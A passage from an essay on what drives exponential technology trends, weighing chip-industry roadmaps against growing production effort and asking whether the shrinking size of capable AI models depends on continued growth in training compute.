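Planning can't be the whole cause. Moore's law had already held for more than 25 years when the first roadmap appeared, and many of the other technologies in these studies improved exponentially without one. The roadmaps also didn't prevent Dennard scaling from ending or DRAM density growth from slowing once the physics became difficult. Planning probably kept progress regular while progress was possible, because it helped each supplier know when to invest.

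Growing effort is another explanation for such trends. If cost falls by a constant percentage a year while total production grows by a constant percentage, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same curve. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. It is therefore hard to tell from past data whether progress depends on time or effort.

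The difference would matter if investment in AI slowed. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the densing law implies that capability density grows 11-fold. Suppose density depends on compute in the way that Wright's law links cost to production. If compute then grew only twofold a year, density would double every eight months instead of every three and a half. Nobody has shown that density depends on compute in this way, but we can't rule it out, because the trend has been measured only during an investment boom.

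AI research has no close equivalent of the chip roadmaps. Companies plan their purchases of chips and power years ahead, and they use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. But they keep their best methods secret, and data suppliers and rival laboratories have no shared schedule for how small a model of a given ability should be next year. Progress also depends partly on new ideas like the transformer, which can't be ordered in advance the way a factory can.

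Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that good ideas for algorithms may always be plentiful, but that most are hard to explore until computers are fast enough. Better methods would then arrive at a rate that depends on the growth of computing power, even if nobody planned them. This fits the history of neural networks reasonably well. If so, the trend in small models would depend on the supply of chips for experiments, even though the finished models run on a phone.
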